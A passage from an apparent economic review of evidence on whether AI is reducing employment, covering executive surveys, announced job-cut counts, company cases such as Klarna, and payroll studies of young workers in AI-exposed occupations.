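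Earnings of AI users who switched jobs grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. The other workers include people who stayed in their jobs, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of AI from the benefit of changing jobs. Easier switching also doesn't create more jobs in total, and may just mean more applicants for each opening.

The results come from an early period, before AI agents could carry out long tasks, and time savings in the United States have grown by about half since then. Humlum and Vestergaard also rely on workers to report their own AI use and their employer's policy. The results cover only Denmark, although it is a good place to look for job losses because hiring and dismissing people there costs about as little as in the United States. The intervals for individual occupations are wide, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect on, say,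 customer support.

### Longer and busier days

Payroll records can miss unpaid evening work, and some evidence suggests that AI increases it. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed the company two days a week and conducted about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*

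AI intensified work at this company, according to an interview by Counts, of Berkeley's business school. People took on work that someone else would previously have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They lost the natural pauses in their day because they sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also worked on several tasks at once, for instance writing code while AI produced an alternative version. Willison (2026), who writes about AI and uses it for work, recognised the pattern and called the productivity boost "exhausting". The study covers only one company, and it has no comparison group to show how busy the staff would have been without AI.

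The wider scope of people's jobs may matter more for employment than the longer days. Suppose a product manager uses saved time to write some simple code instead of asking a developer. The manager works the same hours and would report in a survey that the saved time went to other job tasks, but the company may now need fewer developers. The 85% in Denmark would therefore be compatible with a shrinking team, because the tasks one worker takes on can be tasks another was employed to do.

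*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses time diaries, in which people record how they spend a day. It finds that between 2004 and 2023, greater exposure to AI went together with longer working hours and less leisure. The paper suggests several explanations: AI makes an hour of work more valuable, it helps employers monitor staff, and workers have become willing to accept worse terms. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper adds that competitive labour and product markets amplify the effect. But the diaries end only a year after ChatGPT's release, so most of the period involves older kinds of AI. The study also measures exposure to AI rather than use, so it can't show that the people working longer were the ones using AI.

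Longer hours would add to any fall in employment. The department of 100 needed only 95 people once AI had saved 5% of its time. If everyone also works an extra hour a week, 93 people can do the work.

### Saved hours that employers haven't found

An employer can cut staff in response to time savings only if it knows about them. The St. Louis Fed noted that much early use of AI was informal, so workers could finish sooner without telling their employer and keep the time for themselves. Merola and colleagues report that many firms, especially small and medium-sized ones, lack the performance measures needed to redirect the time. They also find that gains on individual tasks have not yet led to higher measured output, earnings or working hours in Denmark, Korea or the United States.

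Spare time that managers don't know about could delay job losses without preventing them. If a manager discovers in 2027 that a team has had 5% of its time to spare for two years, the manager can leave vacancies unfilled even if AI hasn't improved since 2025. Or the manager might give the team work that has been waiting for years. Surveys of saved time can't predict which the manager will choose, because the workers who answer them don't make that decision.

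Freelancers have less protection, because their clients buy one piece of work at a time and can stop whenever AI does it well enough. Several studies that Merola and colleagues review found demand for routine writing and translation fell on online labour platforms after generative AI spread, while demand for skills such as machine learning rose. These markets adjust much faster than ordinary employment, so they may show early which tasks employers will stop paying people to do. But they are a poor guide to how many jobs will disappear, because an employee usually does many other tasks.

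## What employers say: executive surveys and announced job cuts

Executives should know better than workers whether vacant jobs will be filled, but they may not be candid about it in public. The most useful evidence comes from surveys that central banks help run. Executives have little to gain from exaggerating in these surveys because the results are published as averages rather than individual answers.

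### Little change so far, cuts expected

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked executives how adopting AI had affected the number of employees in their business over the past three years, and how it would affect that number over the next three. Executives could choose a rise of more than 5%, a smaller rise, no effect, a smaller fall, or a fall of more than 5%.

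More than 90% of executives said AI had had no effect on employment so far, but they may have missed small effects. In a firm with 50 employees, a 1% reduction is half a job, too small to notice among the usual arrivals and departures. American workers were saving only about 2% of their hours with AI, so many executives could have missed the effect even if firms had turned all of those savings into job cuts.

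Over the next three years, 63% of executives expected AI to have no effect on employment at their firms, 18% expected a fall of up to 5%, 8% expected a larger fall, and the remaining 11% or so expected a rise. Yotzov and colleagues counted the larger changes as 7.5% and the smaller ones as 2.5%, which gave an average fall of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. The average depends heavily on the 8% who expected larger falls. If their firms shrank by 15% instead of 7.5%, the overall fall would be about 1.3%.

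British executives expected AI to reduce headcount at their firms by 1.4% and American executives by 1.2%, both larger falls than German or Australian executives expected. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise headcount at their employer by 0.5%. The British executives who expected a fall and said how it would happen attributed about two-thirds of it to hiring fewer people and the rest to more existing staff leaving.

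Executives in the four countries also expected AI to raise productivity, measured as sales per employee, by 1.4%. If sales stayed the same, headcount would fall by about 1.4% too. They expected it to fall by half that, so they seem to think extra sales will offset the other half. The American figures, a 2.3% rise in productivity and a 1.2% fall in jobs, have almost the same ratio. But firms may win some of those extra sales from each other, like the translation agencies that all cut their prices, in which case their industry would lose more jobs than its executives expect.

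These executives have a fair record as forecasters. In one of the panels, across about 40,000 past forecasts, each extra percentage point of expected employment growth was associated with about half a point of extra actual growth a year later. But that record covers total headcount over one year, and forecasting AI's contribution over three years is much harder. British expectations also changed quickly, from a fall of 0.8% in early 2025 to a fall of 1.4% by the following winter.

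The British results by industry are also odd, because executives expected the largest falls in employment in wholesale and retail (2%) and in accommodation and food (1.8%), where generative AI is used for less of the work than in offices. Part of the reason may be that Yotzov and colleagues counted robotics and image processing as AI. British shops and hotels also faced a rise in payroll taxes in April 2025, and some executives may have found it hard to separate the effect of the tax rise from that of AI.

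### American finance chiefs

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 American financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives estimated how much AI had changed their firm's total employment in 2025 and how much it would change it in 2026, choosing from seven ranges. The median firm had 118 employees, according to the *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (2026), and just over a fifth of the firms had at least 500.

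Executives reported an average employment change of −0.01% for 2025 at both large and small firms. For 2026, executives at firms with 500 or more employees expected a fall of 0.7%, while those at smaller firms expected a rise of 0.08%. After weighting the answers to match the American economy, Baslandze and colleagues estimated a loss of about 502,000 jobs (95% interval: 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of employment. About three-quarters of the loss was in finance and high-skill services, such as information and professional services.

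This is close to the American forecast in the four-country survey, since 1.2% over three years is 0.4% a year. The Atlanta Fed helped run both surveys, so the two results are not fully independent, but the surveys used separate panels of executives.

Large firms may expect cuts because they have more people doing the same work, so small time savings can more easily add up to whole jobs. Small firms more often linked their gains from AI to reaching customers. If they win those customers from larger firms, AI could move jobs between firms as well as eliminate them.

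Half of the executives said AI would not replace any roles or responsibilities at their company, and 44% described some it would replace. They mentioned replacement about twice as often as improvement for office and administrative support, but mentioned improvement more often for computing and legal occupations. They expected the share of their staff doing routine clerical work, which averaged 19%, to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028.

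The executives also seem to think AI has raised productivity by more than their own figures imply. When asked directly, they said AI had increased output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. But they also estimated AI's effects on revenue and employment, and subtracting the employment effect from the revenue effect gives a productivity gain of only 0.6%. For 2026, their direct estimate was 3.0% and the implied gain was 1.8%.

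Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects improvements that take time to show up in revenue. Price cuts could also explain some of it, because a firm that produces 3% more and charges 3% less earns about the same revenue. The executives may also be overestimating the gain, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

Executives at these firms rated production efficiency as a stronger reason for investing in AI than reducing labour costs, with average scores of 2.9 and 2.0 on a scale from 0 (not a motivation) to 4 (extremely important). Firms that rated product development as very important expected clearly larger productivity gains in 2026 than other firms, but those that stressed labour costs did not. These gains are the executives' own estimates, though, and executives who are enthusiastic about a new product may also be optimistic about its revenue.

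### Why the polls seem to disagree

Other polls of executives give very different results. The accounting firm KPMG found that 9% of chief executives planned AI-related job cuts in 2026. The consultancy Mercer found that 99% of executives expected at least some layoffs within two years. In a November poll by ResumeTemplates.com, which serves job seekers, 56% of American managers thought their employer would definitely or probably cut staff in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026). In an earlier Census Bureau survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that about 27% of firms using AI had replaced some worker tasks with it, but only about 5% had raised or cut their headcount because of it.

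| Poll | Subject of the question | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | AI's net effect on own headcount | Past three years | Over 90% see none |
| Yotzov and colleagues | AI's net effect on own headcount | Next three years | 26% expect a fall |
| Baslandze and colleagues | AI's net effect on own headcount | 2026 | Fall of under 0.4% on average |
| KPMG | Plans for AI-related cuts | 2026 | 9% have them |
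| Mercer | At least some layoffs | Two years | 99% expect them |
| ResumeTemplates.com | Any staff cuts by own employer | Early 2027 | 56% expect them |

Most of the disagreement between the surveys comes from differences in their questions. If a company dismisses 20 people and hires 500, its chief executive should answer yes when asked whether there were any layoffs, but report growth when asked about the net change in headcount.

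Larger companies are also more likely to say yes when a survey asks whether they expect any layoffs. Suppose each group of 100 employees has a 5% chance of at least one layoff in any year. A company with 100 employees then has about a 10% chance of a layoff within two years. A company with 10,000 employees has 100 such groups, and if their risks are independent, it is almost certain to have a layoff in that time. The same risk per group therefore produces figures close to both KPMG's and Mercer's, even if executives in the two surveys expect AI to replace people to the same extent.

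KPMG's figure is also compatible with the 26% who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI would reduce their headcount. KPMG asked about cuts planned for one year, while the 26% were answering about three years, and many of them could reduce headcount just by leaving posts empty. Some pollsters also ask about companies in general, which encourages executives to repeat what they have read in the news, as workers may do when they forecast the job market. Questions about net change at the executive's own firm are far more useful for forecasting employment, because the answers can be added up.

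### Counting announced job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work, publishes a monthly count of job cuts announced by US-based employers and their reasons for them. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) records 75,321 announced cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October, and 692,510 in the first eleven months of the year, down 41% from a year earlier. Much of that fall came from the government, which had announced very large cuts in 2025. Excluding government jobs, announced cuts fell by about a quarter.

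Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the job cuts they announced in November 2026, or 28%, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Cuts attributed to AI that year rose from 120,136 at the end of September to 142,393 at the end of November, about 21% of all announced cuts on both dates. The total through November was 160% higher than in the same months of 2025, when the share was about 5%.

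The monthly figures vary too much to track what AI can do. In October, employers blamed AI for only about 1,300 cuts, or 3% of the total. November's jump may come mostly from two companies named in 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026), the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record.

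Procter & Gamble plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. It could do this over four years by not filling 5–9% of those jobs each year as people retire or resign. If enough people leave, few of the cuts counted in November 2026 will be layoffs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts layoffs whether or not employers announce them, and its count is about 1.6 million in a single month. The AI-related cuts announced in 2026 average about 13,000 a month, or less than 1% of that. A headline that AI causes a fifth of announced job cuts can therefore lead readers to greatly overestimate its share of all layoffs.

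But 1% isn't AI's true share either, because the two counts measure different things. The official figure comes from a survey of employers of all sizes and covers people who have already lost their jobs, including those dismissed for misconduct and those whose seasonal work has ended. Challenger counts planned cuts, mostly at organisations large enough for their announcements to attract attention. Some of those plans take years, some change, and some rely on people leaving voluntarily. If a small accountancy firm dismisses two clerks because of AI, the official count includes them without recording the reason, while Challenger's count leaves them out.

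A third figure comes from the notices that American law requires larger employers to give staff and the authorities before mass layoffs. Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, reported that these notices covered more than 4,000 workers due to lose their jobs that month, including 2,346 at Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream. The notices list a site, a date and the number of jobs affected, so they are a more direct record of layoffs than announcements are, but they miss most smaller cuts.

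### Is AI a pretext?

Companies have several reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. A chief executive who attributes cuts to AI appears to be modernising the company, rather than admitting that sales are weak or that it hired too many people during the pandemic. Many technology companies also sell AI and can present their own cuts as proof that it works. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, more than any other industry.

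A company that says it is cutting jobs "because of AI" may mean that AI already does the work, that it hopes AI soon will, or that it needs the money for chips and data centres. In the last case, people lose their jobs although AI has taken over none of their tasks. Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast say that a plan for cuts must name the work AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). That is a sensible test, because an employer using AI as an excuse would struggle to say which tasks have gone.

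The share of cuts blamed on AI could also grow just because employers change the reason they give. Between 2025 and 2026, AI-related cuts rose by about 88,000 while all other announced cuts halved. Some employers may have blamed AI for cuts that they would have blamed on "restructuring" a year earlier. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, saw a change in November, when consumer products makers and insurers were now tying AI to long-term plans for how work gets done. Those companies don't sell AI, so they have less reason to advertise it, although investors may still reward them for citing it.

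Other incentives lead companies to understate AI's role in reducing employment. Blaming AI can frighten the remaining staff, who may then be less willing to show managers how much time the tools save. It can also annoy customers and attract attention from unions and politicians. The easiest way to avoid these problems is to not replace people who leave, which requires no announcement. Some executives may not know that AI has reduced their headcount, if dozens of managers have each decided they can do without one replacement.

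We can roughly check the Challenger count against what finance chiefs said in private. The finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to eliminate about 502,000 jobs in 2026. If a third of that reduction came from existing staff leaving, the proportion British executives gave, about 167,000 people would leave. The Challenger count of cuts that employers publicly blamed on AI had reached 142,393 by the end of November.

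This match is partly luck. The interval around the survey estimate runs from about 87,000 to 247,000 departures, and the estimate subtracts growth at small firms from cuts at large ones. American employers may also rely on dismissals more than British ones do. Still, the comparison is evidence against the view that companies have invented nearly all of their AI-related cuts, unless executives are also misleading central banks or deceiving themselves. It also suggests that announcements leave out most of the contraction, the roughly 335,000 jobs that would disappear through reduced hiring.

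### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Executive surveys and job-cut announcements don't show whether a particular company is telling the truth. The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known example of an employer that credited AI with shrinking its workforce and later changed course. In February 2024, Klarna said an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats in the assistant's first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna's headcount fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 at the end of 2024.

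Outsourcing companies employed most of Klarna's customer-service agents, so replacing them with AI would barely have affected Klarna's own headcount. That headcount fell mainly because Klarna stopped most hiring in 2023. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that about 20% of staff left each year, as at other technology companies. At that rate, a company that does not fill those vacancies shrinks by more than a third in two years.

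AI may have made the hiring freeze easier to sustain, but Klarna had other reasons to shrink. It had laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and its valuation collapsed that summer. It was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to present itself as a company that AI had made efficient.

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began hiring customer service staff again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna had overestimated how much of the job AI could do well, but it kept the assistant, and its total headcount continued to fall, to below 3,000 by late 2025.

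Commonwealth Bank of Australia fully reversed a plan to cut 45 customer-service jobs. It announced the cuts in July 2025, saying a new AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the staff keep them.

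The bank more likely misjudged how much work the system had removed than used AI as a pretext, since it gained little from cutting 45 jobs out of tens of thousands. Given the gap between perceived and implied productivity gains, we would expect other employers to make the same mistake. The bank's staff could see the mistake because they were answering the calls, and they had a union to contest it. An employer that makes the same mistake by leaving 45 posts empty may never find out, because no one loses a job or has a decision to challenge.

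## Payroll and household data on exposed occupations

Payroll records and household surveys show how many people work in each occupation, so they reflect cuts that employers don't announce, such as leaving posts empty. Researchers use these data to check whether employment has fallen in occupations where AI could do much of the work. To judge whether AI is the reason, they score each occupation's exposure to AI and compare occupations with high and low scores.

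### How to score an occupation

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks of around 800 occupations. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) rated each task by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes. A task gets 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks.

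Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who work for Anthropic, added records of what people do with Claude in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They count a task only if a language model could speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that Claude does by itself get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half. They then average across tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

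Data entry keyers, who type information from documents into computers, score 67% on this measure. The breakdown below is an invented example of how such a score could arise.

| Task | Share of working time | Rating from the task list | Weight from actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data from documents | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Checking entries for errors | 14% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sorting and filing paper | 26% | 0 | 0 |
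| Score for the occupation | | 74% | 67% |

A task gets the top rating even if AI only halves the time it takes, so a score of 67% doesn't mean that AI could replace two-thirds of data entry keyers. The score doesn't measure how much more data entry employers would want if it became cheaper. The ratings can also be too low. The 40% time saving that Noy and Zhang measured in writing tasks would count as zero, because it falls short of half. Eloundou and colleagues also assumed a model that could read only 2,000 words at a time, far fewer than today's models can.

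Actual use of AI falls well short of its potential. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94% of tasks, but use of Claude covered only 33% in early 2026. According to a review for the think tank Brookings, several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. Claude's usage records omit what people do with competing products, and programmers use Claude particularly heavily.

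Researchers typically sort occupations into fifths by exposure score and compare how employment has changed in each, which is a form of difference-in-differences. This comparison can mislead because exposed workers differ from others in many ways. Just before ChatGPT's release, the most exposed quarter of workers in Massenkoff and McCrory's data earned 47% more than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Anything else that hurt well-paid, educated office workers after 2022 could look like an effect of AI.

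### The "Canaries" study

The best-known study of this kind is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which the three Stanford researchers updated in August. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million American workers. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The sample is not nationally representative because it has too many large firms and exposed occupations.

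They report six facts:

1. There is no sign of widespread job loss from AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%.
2. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
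3. The gap has widened steadily, from 15% in July 2025.
4. It comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations.
5. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Where AI mostly assists people, employment is flat or rising.
6. Base pay has changed little in comparison with employment. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

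The 19% figure compares two groups of young workers. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than in the other group (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The 19% overstates the loss if some young people who couldn't find an exposed job took a less exposed one instead. Of every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in exposed occupations and 43 were in less exposed ones. By June 2026, those numbers had changed to about 51 and 47, for a total of 98. If the total would have fallen to 98 anyway, and both groups would have shrunk by the same percentage, employment in exposed occupations is only about 9% lower than it would have been (0.89/0.98 ≈ 0.91).

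The gap is also small relative to the whole workforce. With 10% growth, the 57 exposed jobs per 100 young workers would have become about 63, which is 12 more than the actual number. Since people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, the missing jobs are at most 1.2% of all jobs in it. A loss of that size could be disastrous for graduates in some fields and barely noticeable to most of their older colleagues, as in the department of 100.

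The fifth fact is the best evidence that AI is involved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by how much people use Claude to automate their tasks. An increase of one standard deviation in this use was associated with about 10% lower employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, about 4% lower growth for those aged 26 to 30, and almost no difference for those over 50. The researchers suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate offers, than knowledge gained through practice.

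They call their results descriptive rather than causal and point out three weaknesses: exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the update, adds that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

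### What other records show

The third weakness is that the results may not apply outside ADP's clients. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the relative fall was only 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1.

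The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell relative to unexposed ones by 23 points at ADP firms and 21 points in the survey. In education, health and public administration, the survey shows their employment growing much faster in exposed occupations, while ADP's records show a small relative fall. Some of the difference comes from a change the Census Bureau made in 2024 to how it weights the survey's answers. The ADP result is therefore fairly credible for private office work but a poor guide to the national total.

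Government payroll records support the general pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, studied workers aged 22 to 24 by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of industry-state groups, employment of these workers fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Most of the decline came from reduced hiring.

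The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment was lower. Suppose an industry has 100 young workers and hires 40 a year, a rate of 40%. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 35 a year, the rate is again about 40%, though it hires five fewer people a year. In the department of 100, hiring likewise returned to normal after a year while headcount stayed at 95.

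Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that something changed then, but the speed of the drop is suspicious, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a few months. Employers may have hired less because they expected AI to do more soon, or something else may have happened in late 2022. Tucker also found some evidence of earlier shifts, around the start of the pandemic.

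Economists at the Dallas Fed checked the Stanford findings against the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Their results also suggest that weaker hiring, rather than layoffs, is the main cause of the decline in employment. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* summarises their finding that employment fell with exposure only among younger workers, mainly because fewer people moved straight into work from outside the workforce.

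Massenkoff and McCrory used the same survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no exposure. The gap barely changed after ChatGPT's release, and the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their method could have detected a difference of about 1 percentage point, so it would have picked up a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, but not job losses as small as the time savings workers report.

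Unemployment rates by occupation also miss people who have never worked, such as some new graduates, because the survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. Massenkoff and McCrory looked at new jobs instead and found that people aged 22 to 25 started work in highly exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. This result was only just statistically significant, and they found no such fall among older workers.

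The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked for major shifts in the mix of occupations across the economy. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should be shrinking. In an article for Brookings, its researchers reported that the labour market had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to the Brookings review, the mix has changed about as fast as it did after computers spread commercially from 1984 and the internet from 1996.

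This test can rule out a sudden transformation, but efficiency gains could shrink employment without changing the mix of occupations much. Suppose exposed occupations employ 20 of every 100 workers and shrink by 5%, as the department did. They then employ 19 of 99, or 19.2%, so their share falls by less than 1 percentage point. If AI shrank every occupation by the same percentage, the mix would not change at all.

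### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand, so the increases could have reduced hiring even without AI. According to the Brookings review, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and that the timing fits the rate increases better than it fits AI.

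Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for this view in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to be claiming benefits. Workers in exposed occupations are usually much less likely to claim than other workers. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, and their unemployment risk levelled off after ChatGPT's release instead of rising faster.

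AI exposure appeared to have a large effect on unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their statistical model. The effect disappeared when they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, and the AI terms then explained less than an additional 0.1% of the variation in that risk.

This makes it hard to attribute the overall rise in unemployment claims among exposed workers to AI. But interest rates were high for nearly all of the period after ChatGPT's release, so it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, and any attempt relies heavily on the eight months in 2022 when rates were rising and ChatGPT had not been released. Unemployment was also unusually low in early 2022, so some increase was likely.

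People who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. The claims records therefore miss most of the young people who account for the gap in the ADP data, so the two studies' findings can both be correct for the workers they cover.

Frank and colleagues also looked at recent graduates, using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier ones to enter exposed occupations, but the difference appeared before ChatGPT's release, which is harder to reconcile with AI as the main cause. After the release, graduates whose courses covered more of what language models can do found work faster, and they earned more if they entered highly exposed occupations. We would expect the opposite if AI had made their knowledge worthless. However, the pay figures are estimates by the data company Revelio Labs, and the analysis leaves out graduates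 who found no job within three years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation differently, by comparing occupations that were equally sensitive to rates. The estimated gap for young workers hardly changed. Occupations highly exposed to AI tend not to be highly sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little use for chatbots. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected software companies and banks.

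Tucker's estimate lies between these positions. Interest-rate shocks may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment in exposed industries by mid-2025, but they don't seem to explain the sudden drop in hiring.

A general slowdown in hiring, whatever its cause, could also hurt exposed occupations most. Many require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, while a shop assistant may have started at 18. If every employer hires less, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds falls more in occupations that depend on new graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this but find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, where a hiring slowdown should produce a much smaller one.

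### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Employers of office workers, especially technology companies, hired heavily in 2020 and 2021, so a later fall in hiring could simply be a return to normal.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate how much of the fall this could explain. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, returning the exposed occupations to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022. The remaining 17 points took them well below it.

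However, a company that hired too many 23-year-olds in 2021 might cut hiring of that age group below its usual level for years, especially if hardly anyone quits. If that happened, many of the 2021 recruits would now be 26 to 30, and employment in that age group should have grown faster in exposed occupations than elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that it grew about 5 points more slowly, although chance could explain the difference.

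The gap also extends beyond technology, the industry best known for overhiring. It is almost the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they exclude technology firms. The end of the hiring boom therefore explains much of what happened before ChatGPT, but probably not most of what happened afterwards.

### Remote work and education

Many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home, and new recruits may learn less when their colleagues are not in the office. Employers might therefore prefer experienced staff even without AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably once they account for remote work.

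Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires. The results may differ because of the data, or because Lambert and Schindler identified junior workers by role while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age. Young workers' employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work can't explain that, but older software might. The number of accounting clerks, for instance, was falling decades before generative AI.

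Education makes the largest difference to the results. The table shows the estimated change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026 for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. The estimates use data from firms that ADP has followed since 2018, and the intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Occupational differences accounted for | Relative change | 95% interval |
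|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Accounting for education halves the estimate and makes it statistically indistinguishable from zero at the 95% level. One interpretation is that something other than AI has hurt young graduates. For example, school and university closures during the pandemic may have left them less prepared. In that case, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth.

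But AI may affect employment by replacing the kind of knowledge that degrees provide. If so, comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure, and the larger estimate is more accurate. This is hard to test with the data because exposed occupations and those with many graduates overlap so much. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, no occupation has a workforce in which more than 35% have a degree.

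Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to get around the overlap by looking separately at occupations with few graduates and those with many. Where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30. Poorly prepared graduates can't fully explain this gap. Where more than 70% have a degree, however, employment declined overall and exposure made much less difference. This counts against the view that AI is the main cause, because people expect AI to affect many of these occupations first.

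Comparing employers could help isolate AI's effect, since two firms can hire from the same pool of graduates but differ in whether they use AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's share of employment fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. ADP's records don't name firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to compare states instead. They found that employment of the most exposed young workers fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. Those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

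### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The studies above compare occupations with each other, while the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US compared white-collar employment with its own past trend. Their November 2026 report, which Irwin and Brown describe, puts white-collar employment at about 31.9 million jobs, 1.5 million below the 2005–19 trend.

The shortfall is about 4.5% of the expected number, or less than 0.7 percentage points of growth a year over the seven years since 2019. No jobs are missing if white-collar employment would have grown that much more slowly than the old trend even without AI, which an ageing population or a lasting shift towards jobs in health care could have caused.

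White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, from about 32.6 million. The number of missing jobs also depends on that starting level and on how employment would otherwise have changed over the following three and a half years.

| Assumed growth per year after April 2023 | Expected jobs now | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
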